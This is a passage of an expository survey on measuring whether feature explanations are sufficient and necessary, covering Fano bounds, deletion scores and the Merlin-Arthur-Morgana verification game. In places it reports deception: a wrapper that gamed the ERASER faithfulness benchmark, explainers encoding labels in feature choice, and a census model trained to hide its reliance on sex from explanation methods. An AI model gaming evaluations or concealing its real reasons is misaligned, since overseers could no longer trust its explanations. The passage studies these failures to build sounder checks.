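With duplicates, each feature is perfectly sufficient, and neither is necessary because the other can replace it. With exclusive-or, neither feature alone gives any information about Y, but each is necessary because the other is useless without it. A method that ranks single features by their information would rate both duplicates as essential and both exclusive-or features as worthless. In both examples, the pair is sufficient and necessary.

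The mast and the flag from the boat photographs are duplicates in this sense. Each has a sufficiency gap of zero and a necessity of zero, so neither measure can distinguish them.

### What a predictor can certify

For real data, nobody can calculate these entropies exactly, but a trained predictor can bound them. Its cross-entropy is the average of log₂(1/Q), where Q is the probability that it gave to the outcome that occurred. By the same argument as for the variational lower bound, this average can't fall below the true conditional entropy. So for any predictor that uses only X_S,

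I(Y; X | X_S) ≤ H(Y | X_S) ≤ cross-entropy.

If a predictor's loss averages 0.2 bits, the selected features lack at most 0.2 bits of information, apart from sampling error in measuring the average. The bound holds even if the predictor isn't the best possible, though a better one would tighten it.

Certifying that a set of features is necessary requires showing that H(Y | X_rest) is large, but cross-entropy again bounds this entropy only from above. If a predictor fails to guess Y from the remaining features, they may contain no information about Y, or the predictor may be too weak to find it. For example, encrypting a photograph removes no information, but no ordinary predictor could label the encrypted version. Good predictions from a set can therefore certify that it is sufficient, and good predictions from the remaining features can show that it isn't necessary, but poor predictions from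 the remaining features can't certify that it is.

Knowing how the features relate to one another helps. The chain rule gives

I(Y; X_S | X_rest) ≥ I(Y; X_S) − I(X_S; X_rest).

If S is independent of the other features, the last term is zero, and a predictor that does well with S alone also certifies necessity. This could work in a designed experiment with randomly set features. In ordinary data the features overlap, and one would need an upper bound on the overlap. This is the same difficulty as before, because predictors supply only lower bounds on mutual information.

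Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, train a selector to maximise I(X_S; Y) − I(X_rest; Y), where Y is the output of the model they want to explain. One predictor guesses Y from the selected features, and an adversarial predictor guesses it from the rest. The selector scores well when the first predictor is accurate and the second is not. Each predictor gives a lower bound on its information term, but the difference between two lower bounds doesn't bound the true difference, so the selector can also score well because the adversarial predictor is weak.

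They then hid the selected features and measured how often the original model and a new predictor trained for this task could each recover the original answer from the rest of the input.

| Hidden features | Original model | New predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 25 pixels of a handwritten 3 or 8 | 74.7% | 99.7% |
| Ten words of a film review | 59.1% | 81.8% |

The 25 pixels look important when judged by the original model, but the new predictor can almost always recover the answer from the rest of the image. Some of its success may come from encoding, since the selector has access to the model's answer and the hidden pixels leave a visible pattern of zeros. For the reviews, the predictor achieved 81.8 percent, but a better one might recover more.

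Papers often report accuracy instead of cross-entropy, and Fano's inequality converts one into a bound on the other. Suppose a predictor guesses one of K classes and is wrong with probability e. To correct its guesses, someone could send a message saying whether each guess is right, which costs at most

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits on average. If the guess is wrong, the message must also say which of the other K − 1 classes is right, which costs at most log₂(K − 1) further bits. Hence

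H(Y | X_S) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1).

With ten classes and 5 percent error, this bound is 0.286 + 0.05 × 3.17, or about 0.45 bits. If the classes are equally common, the features carry at least 2.87 of the 3.32 bits available. For Liang and colleagues' digits, an error of 0.3 percent between two classes leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty, so hiding the 25 pixels removed almost no information, provided their positions still count as visible.

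Fano's inequality is useful when a predictor is accurate but overconfident. One confident mistake can make the cross-entropy very large but counts as only one error. The resulting bound is still an average over inputs, however. With ten equally common digits, a 5 percent error rate could mean the predictor gets half of the 7s wrong and everything else right.

### From the model's answer to the true label

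In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) use Fano's inequality to connect the explainability of a classifier with the explainability of its task. Their networks classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms joined by bonds. An explanation is a small part of the graph. They call a classifier explainable if, once the explanation is known, the whole graph provides at most ζ bits of further information about the classifier's output. They call a task explainable if the same holds for the true label. Neither property implies the other. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly explainable, however complicated the task is.

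For an accurate classifier, though, the two are close. Anything the full graph adds about the true label is either information about the classifier's answer, which is at most ζ bits, or information about the label that remains unknown even after seeing that answer. Fano's inequality limits the latter. If the classifier errs with probability e, the explanation lacks at most

ζ + h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

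bits about the true label. For two classes, 5 percent error and ζ = 0.1, this comes to 0.39 bits out of a possible 1. The classifier's errors account for most of it, so even a perfect explanation of this classifier would only guarantee a gap below 0.29 bits.

The theorem requires that if one graph's explanation also occurs inside another graph, the second graph gets the same explanation. This prevents encoding, because seeing the explanation already reveals what the selector chose. In the other direction, Zheng and colleagues prove that if a two-class task is explainable and its unavoidable error is small, any classifier close to the best achievable accuracy is explainable too. This result is still about information, and it doesn't show that the classifier computes its answer from the part of the graph given as the explanation, just as the flag does not explain a network that detects masts.

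### Deleting parts of the input

Zheng and colleagues consider the mutual information itself impractical to estimate, since there are so many possible graphs. Researchers more often delete part of the input and run the original model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, the text benchmark that Hsia and colleagues later gamed, define two scores of this kind. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its original answer on text x, and r is the highlighted part, then

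comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

Suppose a model is 90 percent confident in its answer, 85 percent when it sees only the highlighted words, and 30 percent when it sees only the others. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence without the highlighted words, here 0.60, and sufficiency is the drop with only those words, here 0.05. Both scores are good, since a lower sufficiency score is better. On e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the model judges whether one follows from the other, LIME's highlights scored 0.437 for comprehensiveness and 0.389 for sufficiency, while random highlights scored 0.081 and 0.487. DeYoung and colleagues offer the scores as a starting point and call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

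The scores resemble necessity and the sufficiency gap, but m(r) differs from the probability of the answer given the highlighted words. That probability would be an average over all realistic texts that contain those words, whereas m(r) comes from running the model on a fragment that may be unlike anything in its training data.

Strange-looking fragments are less of a problem for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. The model running on fragments is a predictor like any other, so if it recovers its original answers from a fixed set of features, the cross-entropy bound holds however strange the fragments look. A bad sufficiency score proves little, because a predictor trained on fragments might do better. When a comprehensiveness score is high, the model's confidence may have fallen because the deleted words mattered or because the remaining text looks odd. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper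 exploited this ambiguity by reporting no confidence whenever it detected that the highlighted words were missing.

Unlike conditional entropy, comprehensiveness can distinguish the mast from the flag, because only painting over the mast changes the network's answer. But the result depends on what replaces the deleted feature, and with some replacements it reflects the network's reaction to strange inputs more than its ordinary behaviour.

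Zheng and colleagues examined the equivalent scores for graphs. In one of their datasets, the part of a molecule that makes it likely to cause mutations consists of two bonds, and a molecule made of only those bonds looks unlike the training data. They therefore propose deleting less. To test whether the explanation matters, they remove each of its connections with a probability of 10 percent. To test whether it is enough, they keep all of it and 90 percent of everything else. The altered graphs stay closer to real ones, but the changes are also smaller, and the scores can't evaluate an explanation if no connections are deleted.

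Zheng and colleagues compared the scores by damaging the known correct explanations in four datasets by varying amounts. A good score for the effect of removing an explanation should fall steadily as the damage increases, giving a rank correlation of −1. With one type of network, the usual score had correlations of 0.23, 0.10, −0.92 and −0.19, while the new version had −0.99 on one dataset and −1.00 on the other three. With another type of network, both versions had a correlation of +1.00 on one of the datasets, so they ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this network generalised poorly there. The new version also does not penalise size, so an explanation consisting of the whole graph still gets the best possible score.

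The forecasting system in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* avoids strange inputs by replacing hidden stretches of the past with the usual seasonal pattern at the current level, which is plausible behavior for a time series. With the level, scale and seasonal pattern fixed, the final step of the forecast uses only the selected deviations from that pattern, about 14 to 20 percent of the observations, so these deviations are sufficient for the forecast by construction. However, the part of the network that selects them reads the whole history, so hidden observations can still influence the forecast by affecting which deviations are selected.

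### Sufficient reasons

Computer scientists who use logic to study explanations have a stricter notion. A sufficient reason for a prediction is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be altered to change the prediction while the other features stay fixed.

Under these logical definitions, necessity is easier to prove than sufficiency. A single altered input that changes the prediction establishes a contrastive reason, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Establishing a sufficient reason requires ruling out every possible alteration. The reverse holds for the information-theoretic definitions, where a single good predictor can certify sufficiency but proving necessity requires ruling out every predictor. The difference arises because the logical definitions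 concern how the model responds to altered inputs, including unrealistic ones, while conditional entropy concerns what an observer could infer from real data.

Explanations that must guarantee the prediction however the other features change are often very large, so many researchers require only that it hold with some minimum probability. A set of features is then sufficient for an input if at least a fraction δ of the inputs that share those features' values receive the same prediction. Adding a true feature to the set can lower this fraction, making the explanation less sufficient. Suppose a network answers "boat" if a photograph contains a mast or a sail, and each appears independently in half of all photographs. For a photograph with a sail but no mast, the fraction is 0.75 when no features are selected. Selecting the absence of a mast lowers it to 0.5, because only half of the photographs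 without a mast contain a sail.

Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that this can't happen on average over all inputs. When a single set of features applies to every input, adding a feature never lowers the average fraction. One can therefore start with all the features and keep removing the least useful one until removing any other would push the average below δ. On a finite dataset, this takes a reasonable amount of time even for neural networks. Finding such a set for an individual prediction, which is what most users want, is NP-hard, so an efficient general method almost certainly doesn't exist.

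The average fraction also puts limits on the sufficiency gap. If it equals v and the network has K possible answers, then

−log₂ v ≤ H(Y | X_S) ≤ h(1 − v) + (1 − v) log₂(K − 1),

where Y is the network's answer. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality. The upper one is Fano's inequality, applied to a predictor that copies the answer of another random input with the same selected values. For ten classes and v = 0.95, the gap lies between 0.07 and 0.45 bits.

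In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Gur and Eliav (2025) train a network to produce sufficient reasons for its own predictions. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), gives the network a second output that marks which features to keep. During training, the network processes each input twice, the second time with all unmarked features replaced. The training rewards correct predictions, agreement between the two passes and small explanations. Because the network trains on many of these mixed inputs, they differ less from the data it has learned from.

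They tried three kinds of replacement: the most damaging small changes an attack could find, random values, and zeros. On handwritten digits, they compared SST with Anchors and SIS, two methods that search for sufficient features in an ordinary trained network. The table gives the share of images for which the network's answer stayed the same.

| Method | Small adversarial changes | Random values | Zeros |
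|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| SST, trained separately for each | 99.3% | 99.1% | 96.5% |

The same pixels highlighted by Anchors are sufficient for nearly every image or for hardly any, depending on the values given to the hidden pixels. A claim that some features are sufficient is therefore incomplete without a description of how the others were treated. The adversarial column doesn't prove sufficiency, because an attack can miss a damaging change. It also covers only changes of at most 0.12 to each hidden pixel, which are much smaller than deleting the pixel.

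With random replacements, SST kept only 0.65 percent of the pixels, or about five per image. Because the same network chooses the pixels and classifies the image from them, their positions may encode the digit, and checking that network against itself wouldn't reveal this. The explanation would still be sufficient in the logical sense, since the network gives the same answer. On ImageNet, with adversarial replacements, SST reduced accuracy by 4.7 percent, and its explanations were sufficient for only 81 percent of images.

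### Counting explanations that repeat

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, compare real inputs with one another, so they need neither trained predictors nor altered inputs. Suppose a system labels a landscape "savannah" and explains this with "contains a zebra". Consistency is the probability that another picture with the same explanation also gets the label "savannah". Sufficiency is the probability that another picture containing a zebra gets that label, even if the system's explanation for that picture mentions a baobab tree instead. This kind of sufficiency is the average precision of the explanations.

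Encoding shows up as a gap between the two measures. Consistency includes the information in the system's choice to mention the zebra, while sufficiency includes only the information that a zebra is there. The corner-pixel code from the previous section would have perfect consistency, because each pixel position always stands for the same digit. Its sufficiency would be no better than guessing, because those pixels are black in every image.

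To estimate either measure, Dasgupta and colleagues take a sample of inputs. For each input, they find the others in the sample that match its explanation and count how many received the same prediction. An explanation that matches no other input in the sample scores zero. They prove that the estimate becomes accurate once the sample is large compared with the number of different explanations. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 requires nearly 7,000 samples per possible explanation, but far fewer can be enough in practice. For a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations and a true score of 1, the estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 samples.

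They also tested four ways of highlighting words in film reviews, using a simple linear classifier.

| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency | Share of unique explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight | 0.69 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 44% |
| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 39% |
| Every word | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Highlighting every word is perfectly sufficient, so the true scores in the last row are both 1. The estimates are zero because no two reviews are identical. The consistency of 0.37 for the first word is also too low, since the true value can't be below 0.5 with two classes. The estimator tends to underestimate, so a high score from a large sample is good evidence of sufficiency, but a low one may only mean that the explanations rarely repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this problem in general. If explanations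 never repeat, an explainer with a true score of 1 and another with a true score of 0.5 can produce the same data.

### Bounding both at once

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) considers explanations that must meet both standards. It uses the model's average output when some features are fixed and the rest are drawn at random. A set of features is sufficient to within ε if fixing it brings this average within ε of the original output. It is necessary to within ε if fixing everything else leaves the average within ε of the baseline, the average output for a completely random input. This standard of necessity is strict, since the remaining features must reveal almost nothing. If the output is the number of heads in two coin tosses, for example, neither toss is necessary by this standard, because fixing the other shifts the average by half a head.

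The method minimises a weighted sum of the two errors, with weight α on sufficiency and 1 − α on necessity. Neither error can be negative, so if the sum is ε, the sufficiency error is at most ε/α and the necessity error at most ε/(1 − α). With equal weights and a sum of 0.05, both are at most 0.1. Computing the bound requires the model's average output under realistic replacements, which the experiments on images could only approximate.

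A sufficient set and a necessary set can differ, but they often have to overlap. Suppose the sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are added, and the original output differs from the baseline by more than 2ε. If the two sets had no feature in common, the features outside the necessary set would include the whole sufficient set. Fixing the features outside the necessary set would then have to bring the average output within ε of both the original output and the baseline, which is impossible.

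On brain scans with several haemorrhages, the sufficient sets marked one or two of them and never all. The necessary sets included at least part of every one, because any haemorrhage left visible could still trigger the diagnosis. As in the duplicates example, a doctor who saw only the sufficient set might conclude that the model had missed the other bleeds. In photographs of smiling people, the mouth alone was sufficient. But when a generative model filled in a hidden mouth from the rest of the face, it kept producing smiles. When the dimples and eyes were hidden as well, about half of the new faces were no longer smiling.

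Other researchers define both properties causally. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes the probability of necessity as how often, among cases with both a feature and an outcome, removing the feature would have removed the outcome. The probability of sufficiency is how often, among cases with neither, adding the feature would have produced the outcome. For the network that detects masts, the mast scores 1 on both and the flag scores 0 on both, whereas mutual information could not distinguish them. In the exclusive-or example, turning X₁ on also scores 1 on both, although X₁ alone carries no information about Y. The causal definitions keep the other feature at its actual value, while the sufficiency gap averages over it.

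*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) bounds the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient when nobody can observe the same case with and without it. If adding a feature would produce the outcome in 90 percent of cases, and removing it would prevent the outcome in 80 percent, then both are true in 70 to 80 percent of cases. For a drug, such bounds may be the best available, since a patient either takes it or doesn't. With an AI model, one can run the same input with and without the feature and count the cases where both are true, but the count means little unless the altered inputs are realistic.

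An explanation can do well on sufficiency but badly on necessity, or the reverse. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, found that features which LIME or SHAP ranked highly in models of oil and gas prospects did not always rank highly for necessity or sufficiency. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) therefore optimises the joint probability of sufficiency and necessity directly, by adjusting the regions of inputs that an explanation covers. In its comparison, an existing method called FANS scored 0.998 for necessity on a credit dataset but only 0.539 for sufficiency, and its joint score was 0.538.

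## Can a guarantee be computed from measured error rates?

Dasgupta and colleagues estimate how sufficient an explanation is by counting other inputs that match it. This works only if explanations repeat, but a patch of a photograph large enough to show a boat will probably never occur twice in the same dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues avoid the counting by having three programs play a game. Anyone with test data can measure how often the programs fail, and a theorem converts those rates into a lower bound on the information in the selected features.

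The players are Merlin, Morgana and Arthur. Merlin and Morgana each receive an input together with its true class. Merlin selects features to lead Arthur to that class, and Morgana selects features to lead him to a wrong one. Arthur sees one selection at a time, without knowing who made it, and either names a class or answers "Don't know!". The names Merlin and Arthur come from a protocol in complexity theory, where a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. Such a protocol is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of true statements, and sound if no dishonest prover can convince the verifier of false ones.

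In the classifier, the completeness error ε_c is how often Arthur fails to name the right class when Merlin selects the features. The soundness error ε_s is how often Arthur names a wrong class when Morgana selects them. "Don't know!" therefore counts as an error only when Merlin selects the features. Wäldchen and colleagues calculate each error separately for two classes and use the worse figure, so good results on boats can't make up for bad results on islands.

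### How Morgana makes encoding costly

Suppose every photograph of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin could select a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would learn this code and classify every photograph correctly, even though sea and sky are equally common in both classes. L2X similarly encoded digits in the positions of pixels.

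Morgana can use the same code to fool Arthur. Every boat photograph also contains sky, so Morgana selects the sky and Arthur answers "island". Completeness is perfect, but the soundness error is 100 percent. Arthur can avoid these mistakes only by answering "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, and then Merlin's code fails too. Merlin has to select something that Morgana can't find in photographs of the other class, such as a mast.

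Penalizing soundness error also discourages hiding control-flow features. In a noiseless version of Puli and colleagues' three-bit example, the label copies a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. If Merlin shows only the relevant bit and Arthur repeats its value, Arthur is always right. But Morgana can show the irrelevant bit, which has the wrong value half the time, so the soundness error is 50 percent. If Merlin also shows c, and Arthur answers "Don't know!" unless he sees both c and the bit it selects, the completeness and soundness errors are both zero.

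Wäldchen and colleagues checked this on images of the digits 1 to 5. Fano's inequality converts Arthur's error rate into an upper limit on his uncertainty about the digit after seeing Merlin's selection. If the selected pixels alone leave more uncertainty than that, the difference must come from Merlin's choice of pixels. This difference measures the cheating. Without Morgana, Arthur's error stayed low as the selections shrank, although the pixels carried less and less information about the digit. With Morgana, measured cheating fell to zero even for small selections, and Arthur made more errors instead.

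A predecessor of Morgana appears in a 2019 game by Shiyu Chang and colleagues, which has a separate verifier and pair of provers for each class. They showed that provers do best by choosing features that reveal a lot about the class, but assumed that features are independent and that everyone plays perfectly. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) uses a single prover, which argues for a randomly chosen class. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves that its game has perfect completeness and soundness exactly when the players are in an equilibrium where the verifier commits to a strategy first. None of these results covers a system that makes mistakes, and often no perfect strategy exists when Merlin may show only a few pixels.

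It also matters that Arthur judges each selection separately. In AI debate, a related proposal from 2018, the judge hears both sides together. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case where this allows Merlin to succeed with uninformative features. Each input is a pair of neighbouring numbers, such as (3, 4) or (5, 4), and the class depends on which position holds the smaller one. Apart from the ends of the range, each number occurs equally often in both classes. Merlin always reveals the smaller number, and Arthur assumes that any number seen alone is the smaller one. If Morgana reveals the other number, Arthur sees the whole pair and classifies it correctly. If he had to judge Morgana's number alone, he would mistake it for the smaller one and choose the wrong class every time.

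### From precision to bits

The theorems concern precision, the probability that another input with the same feature has the same class. Wäldchen and colleagues treat everything that Merlin selects from an input, such as a set of pixels with their values, as one feature. If y is a random input, M(y) the feature that Merlin selects from it, x another random input and c the true class, the average precision is

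Pr(M) = E_y[ P_x( c(x) = c(y) | x contains M(y) ) ].

A mast that occurs only in boat photographs has a precision of 1, while a patch of sky that is equally common in both classes has a precision of 0.5. Precision is a probability over all inputs that contain the feature, including those where Merlin would not have selected it. Encoding the class in Merlin's choice of features therefore can't raise their precision.

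For two classes, the entropy that remains after seeing a feature of precision p is h(p), where h is the function used in Fano's inequality. Since h is concave, its average over many features can't exceed its value at their average precision. Hence

average information ≥ H(c) − h(Pr(M)).

If the classes are equally common and the average precision is 0.9, the features provide at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits on average. If the proven lower bound on precision is below 0.5, the guarantee is zero bits, because the true precision could be exactly 0.5.

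Unequal classes weaken the guarantee. If 95 percent of the photographs show islands, the initial uncertainty about the class is only 0.29 bits, and always guessing "island" would be right 95 percent of the time. Even an average precision of 0.93 then guarantees nothing, because h(0.93) is 0.37 bits, which makes the bound negative.

As in the earlier mast calculation, information here means the fall in class entropy when someone learns that a feature is present, averaged over Merlin's selections. This can be much larger than the mutual information between the class and a present-or-absent variable when the feature is rare. Suppose a particular pattern of rigging occurs in 0.1 percent of the photographs, all of them boats, and the two classes are equally common. Learning that the pattern is present removes the full bit of uncertainty about the class. But the present-or-absent variable has an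 entropy of only 0.011 bits, which limits its mutual information with any label, and its mutual information with the class is about 0.001 bits. The larger figure measures how much learning that the feature is present reduces uncertainty about a photograph that contains it, which is closer to what someone reading an explanation wants to know.

Some features can also be poor even when the average precision is high. By Markov's inequality, an average precision of 0.93 means that at least 72 percent of Merlin's selections have a precision of 0.75 or more. The other 28 percent could be worse, and the theorem doesn't show which selections they are.

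### Ideal players, and a picture full of fish

Wäldchen and colleagues first consider an Arthur and a Morgana who play perfectly, while Merlin may follow any strategy. An input counts as a failure if Merlin's feature doesn't lead Arthur to the right class, or if Morgana can find one that leads him to the wrong class. Let ε_M be the lowest failure rate that any Arthur can achieve against the strongest Morgana. By Theorem 2.7, there is a part of the data, D′, with a probability of at least 1 − ε_M, where Merlin's features have a precision of exactly 1, meaning that they leave no uncertainty about the class.

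The proof works by discarding every input on which Arthur fails. If a feature Merlin used for one of the remaining boats also occurred in one of the remaining islands, Morgana could have selected it from the island, and Arthur would have answered "boat". That answer would have been a failure, so the island would already have been discarded.

The precision over the whole dataset can still be less than 1 − ε_M, as Wäldchen and colleagues show with an example of 14 pictures of fish and fruit.

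| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Six pictures | One fish each, all different | One fruit each, all different |
| One picture | All six fruits | All six fish |

Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever possible, and Arthur answers accordingly. This works for twelve of the pictures and fails for the two crowded ones, which are also the only two where Morgana can deceive Arthur, so ε_M is 1/7. Yet each fish appears in exactly one picture of each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it provides no information about the class. With a hundred kinds of fish and fruit instead of six, the failure rate would fall below one percent and the precision would still be 0.5.

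Theorem 2.7 still holds, since each fish and each fruit determines the class once the two crowded pictures are removed. But Merlin is encoding in Puli and colleagues' sense. When a particular fish is present, both classes are equally likely, but learning that Merlin selected it raises the probability of class A to 6/7, if Merlin picks at random from the crowded picture. Morgana can exploit this code only in pictures that contain the other class's features, and those features are concentrated in very few pictures.

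Asymmetric feature correlation, written κ, measures this crowding. Take a set of features F and look only at inputs that contain at least one of them. For a feature z in F and a class l, let

κ_l(z, F) = P(x contains z | x in the other class) / P(x contains z | x in class l).

For the fish and class A, the numerator is 1, because the only picture in class B with any fish contains them all. The denominator is 1/6, so the ratio is 6. For each input from class l that contains a feature from F, one finds the largest ratio among those features, then averages these ratios over all such inputs. κ is the largest such average over both classes and all possible sets F. For the fish and fruit, κ is 6.

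### Players who make mistakes

A real Morgana won't find every feature that could deceive Arthur. Theorem 2.11 allows for this with the relative success rate α, which compares Morgana with Merlin on inputs that contain one of the features Merlin successfully uses. If Merlin convinces Arthur of "boat" for 90 percent of the boats containing such a feature, and Morgana does so for 45 percent of the islands containing one, the ratio is 0.5. The rate α is the lower of the two classes' ratios. Morgana doesn't have to be perfect, or to find features that Merlin couldn't. If B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, then

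Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B).

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the classes are equally common, the completeness error is 0.05, the soundness error is 0.02 and Morgana finds a deceptive feature whenever one exists. The features with which Merlin convinces Arthur of "boat" must occur in at least 95 percent of boat photographs. They can occur in at most 2 percent of island photographs, since Morgana could otherwise deceive Arthur more often than the soundness error allows. The odds that a photograph with at least one of these features shows an island are therefore at most 0.02 to 0.95. A single feature can have worse odds than the whole set, and κ limits how much worse they can be on average. Multiplying the odds by κ and converting them to a probability gives the fraction in the formula. The remaining ε_c allows for photographs where Merlin fails, because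 their features may have no precision.

| κ, with α = 1 | Average precision at least | Information at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0 bits |

The same two error rates can thus support a fairly strong guarantee or none at all, and the guarantee disappears once κ reaches about 39. Since κ and α appear only as the ratio κ/α, a Morgana with a tenth of Merlin's success rate weakens the guarantee as much as a κ of 10. The weaker bound reflects how low precision can actually be. In the fish-and-fruit data, the true precision is 0.5, and the bound approaches 0.5 as the number of fish and fruits grows.

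### Constants that nobody has measured

Wäldchen and colleagues concede that nobody can bound κ usefully for most real datasets. They prove that κ can't exceed the largest number of possible features in one input. For a digit image of 784 pixels, that number is in the hundreds if features are square patches of a fixed size, but 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, if any set of pixels counts as a feature. Even with κ at 784 and a completeness error of 0.05, guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 would require a soundness error of about one in 16,000. The standard MNIST test set has only 10,000 images, too few to measure an error rate that small.

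The proof needs κ only for the features that Merlin uses, and this value may be much smaller than the maximum over all sets. But measuring even this value would require knowing how often each of those features occurs in each class, and anyone who knew that could calculate the precision directly, without the game.

In *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, Wäldchen (2023) argues that a large κ may be harmless because it is hard to exploit. He considers a Merlin and an Arthur who collude to use the least precise features they can while keeping both error rates low. They need features that occur in many inputs of one class, while very few inputs of the other class contain any of them. He shows that finding such features is at least as hard as finding the most densely connected group of a given size in a network, an NP-hard problem. If a further conjecture about such networks holds, no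 efficient method can always come within a factor of m^(1/8) of the worst deception possible, where m is the number of possible features. For a million features, that factor is about 5.6.

This gives some reassurance but no guarantee, as Wäldchen acknowledges. The result concerns the hardest cases, and training a classifier is also NP-hard in the hardest cases, yet neural networks do it well on real data. The worst deception can also be about m times as bad as the error rates suggest, so deception that falls short of the worst by a factor of m^(1/8) could still be far worse than they suggest. Wäldchen also argues that deceptive features learned in training would have to work on new test data. That makes an elaborate code based on particular training images unlikely, but a simple code that exploits a regularity in the data could still work.

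The relative success rate α is easier to control. Merlin and Morgana can use the same search method, or Morgana can get more time. For small tables, Morgana can try every combination of columns, as there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven out of fourteen. But equal computing power doesn't always mean equal success. Wäldchen and colleagues describe images in one class that have k bright pixels whose values add up to a fixed number. Each has a counterpart in the other class that contains the same pixels among many others. Merlin can show all the bright pixels of the sparse image, but Morgana has to find a subset with the right sum in its counterpart, which is NP-hard. Arthur can then classify perfectly from features that reveal nothing about the class. Wäldchen and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in practice, which is plausible, but they haven't measured α on a realistic dataset.

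People who use the theorem have tended to assume values for its constants that remove their effect. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to language models that answer questions from supplied documents, and sets κ, α and B to about 1. It argues that heavily skewed data are unlikely among thousands of random samples, but κ is a property of the data, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. In the paper's example, 90 percent completeness and 90 percent soundness together guarantee 0.28 bits. The guarantee would fall to 0.07 bits if κ were 3, and to zero if κ were 6.

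*Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu's web article about the same work, summarizes the method as "Two error rates in, a guaranteed floor out." She also writes that imperfect searches by Merlin and Morgana can only make the bound more cautious, but this is true only of Merlin. A weak Merlin raises the completeness error, whereas a weak Morgana misses features that would have deceived Arthur, which makes the soundness error look too small. The theorem corrects for this through α, but only if α is known. Parcalabescu reports that the search method agreed closely with an exhaustive search, which is better evidence about Morgana than an assumption but is not evidence about κ.

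The error rates themselves are estimates too. Wäldchen and colleagues show that with N test inputs from each class, both true rates lie within

√( ln(4/η) / 2N )

of the measured ones, or below them, with probability at least 1 − η. For 10,000 inputs per class and 95 percent confidence, this margin is 0.015. Adding it to the error rates of 0.05 and 0.02 reduces the guarantee from 0.63 to 0.53 bits for κ = 1, and from 0.23 to 0.08 bits for κ = 10.

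A further correction is necessary if the test data differ from the world. In one well-known image collection, water is a strong sign of a boat, though water in the world often has no boat on it. Merlin could select water, and Morgana would have little to exploit because the collection contains too few images of water without boats. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that the explanation is still useful, since an odd feature that passes the test shows where the dataset may be biased.

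### Testing the bound on digits

To compare the bound with the true precision, Wäldchen and colleagues needed features that occur in more than one image. They used MNIST, restricted to two digits at a time (2 and 4, or 6 and 9). Merlin and Morgana could each select up to k pixels, using either an optimiser that searched each image for the best selection or a neural network trained to predict it. Arthur trained on both players' selections, with more weight on resisting Morgana. For each feature that Merlin selected, the researchers then looked for other MNIST images with the same values at the same pixels. One feature from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16 images, all 2s.

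The calculated bound, which assumed that neither κ nor 1/α is large, was always below the measured precision. It was close for large selections but fell sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to fail on one of the digits and the theorem uses the error rate of the worse class. The bound was also too low when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana an optimiser, because Morgana could search each test image directly while Merlin relied on what it had learned from the training images.

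These results fit the theory, but they don't show that κ is small. A dataset can contain a set of features with a large κ, but if Merlin never uses them, his features will still be precise. Distinguishing 2s from 4s is also easy, since many groups of pixels are enough to do it. The comparison was possible only because the images are so simple that selections recur, which doesn't happen in the cases the game was designed for.

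### Hiding a forbidden reason

Manipulation is a harder test. Wäldchen and colleagues used American census records to simulate an employer who accepts only men but wants to hide it. Merlin could show Arthur only one column per person, and "sex" was one of the options. They then added a penalty to Merlin's training for choosing it. At first, they removed the marital status and relationship columns because both are closely tied to sex.

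When Arthur didn't have to resist Morgana, the deception worked. Merlin showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and Arthur learned to infer a person's sex from the column shown. When Arthur had to reach a soundness of at least 90 percent, Merlin went back to showing "sex", even though the penalty for doing so was the same. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide the "sex" column, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45 percent, close to chance, so the discrimination stopped.

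Ordinary explanation methods did much worse. Wäldchen and colleagues trained standard networks on the same task, with a penalty whenever one of six popular methods highlighted "sex". Each network was right more than 98 percent of the time, and its explanation gave "sex" little weight. A network without access to the "sex" column could reach only 75 percent, so the manipulated networks must have been using it. Anders and colleagues used tricks that change how a network treats unrealistic inputs. Such tricks have little effect on the game because Merlin and Morgana both select from real records.

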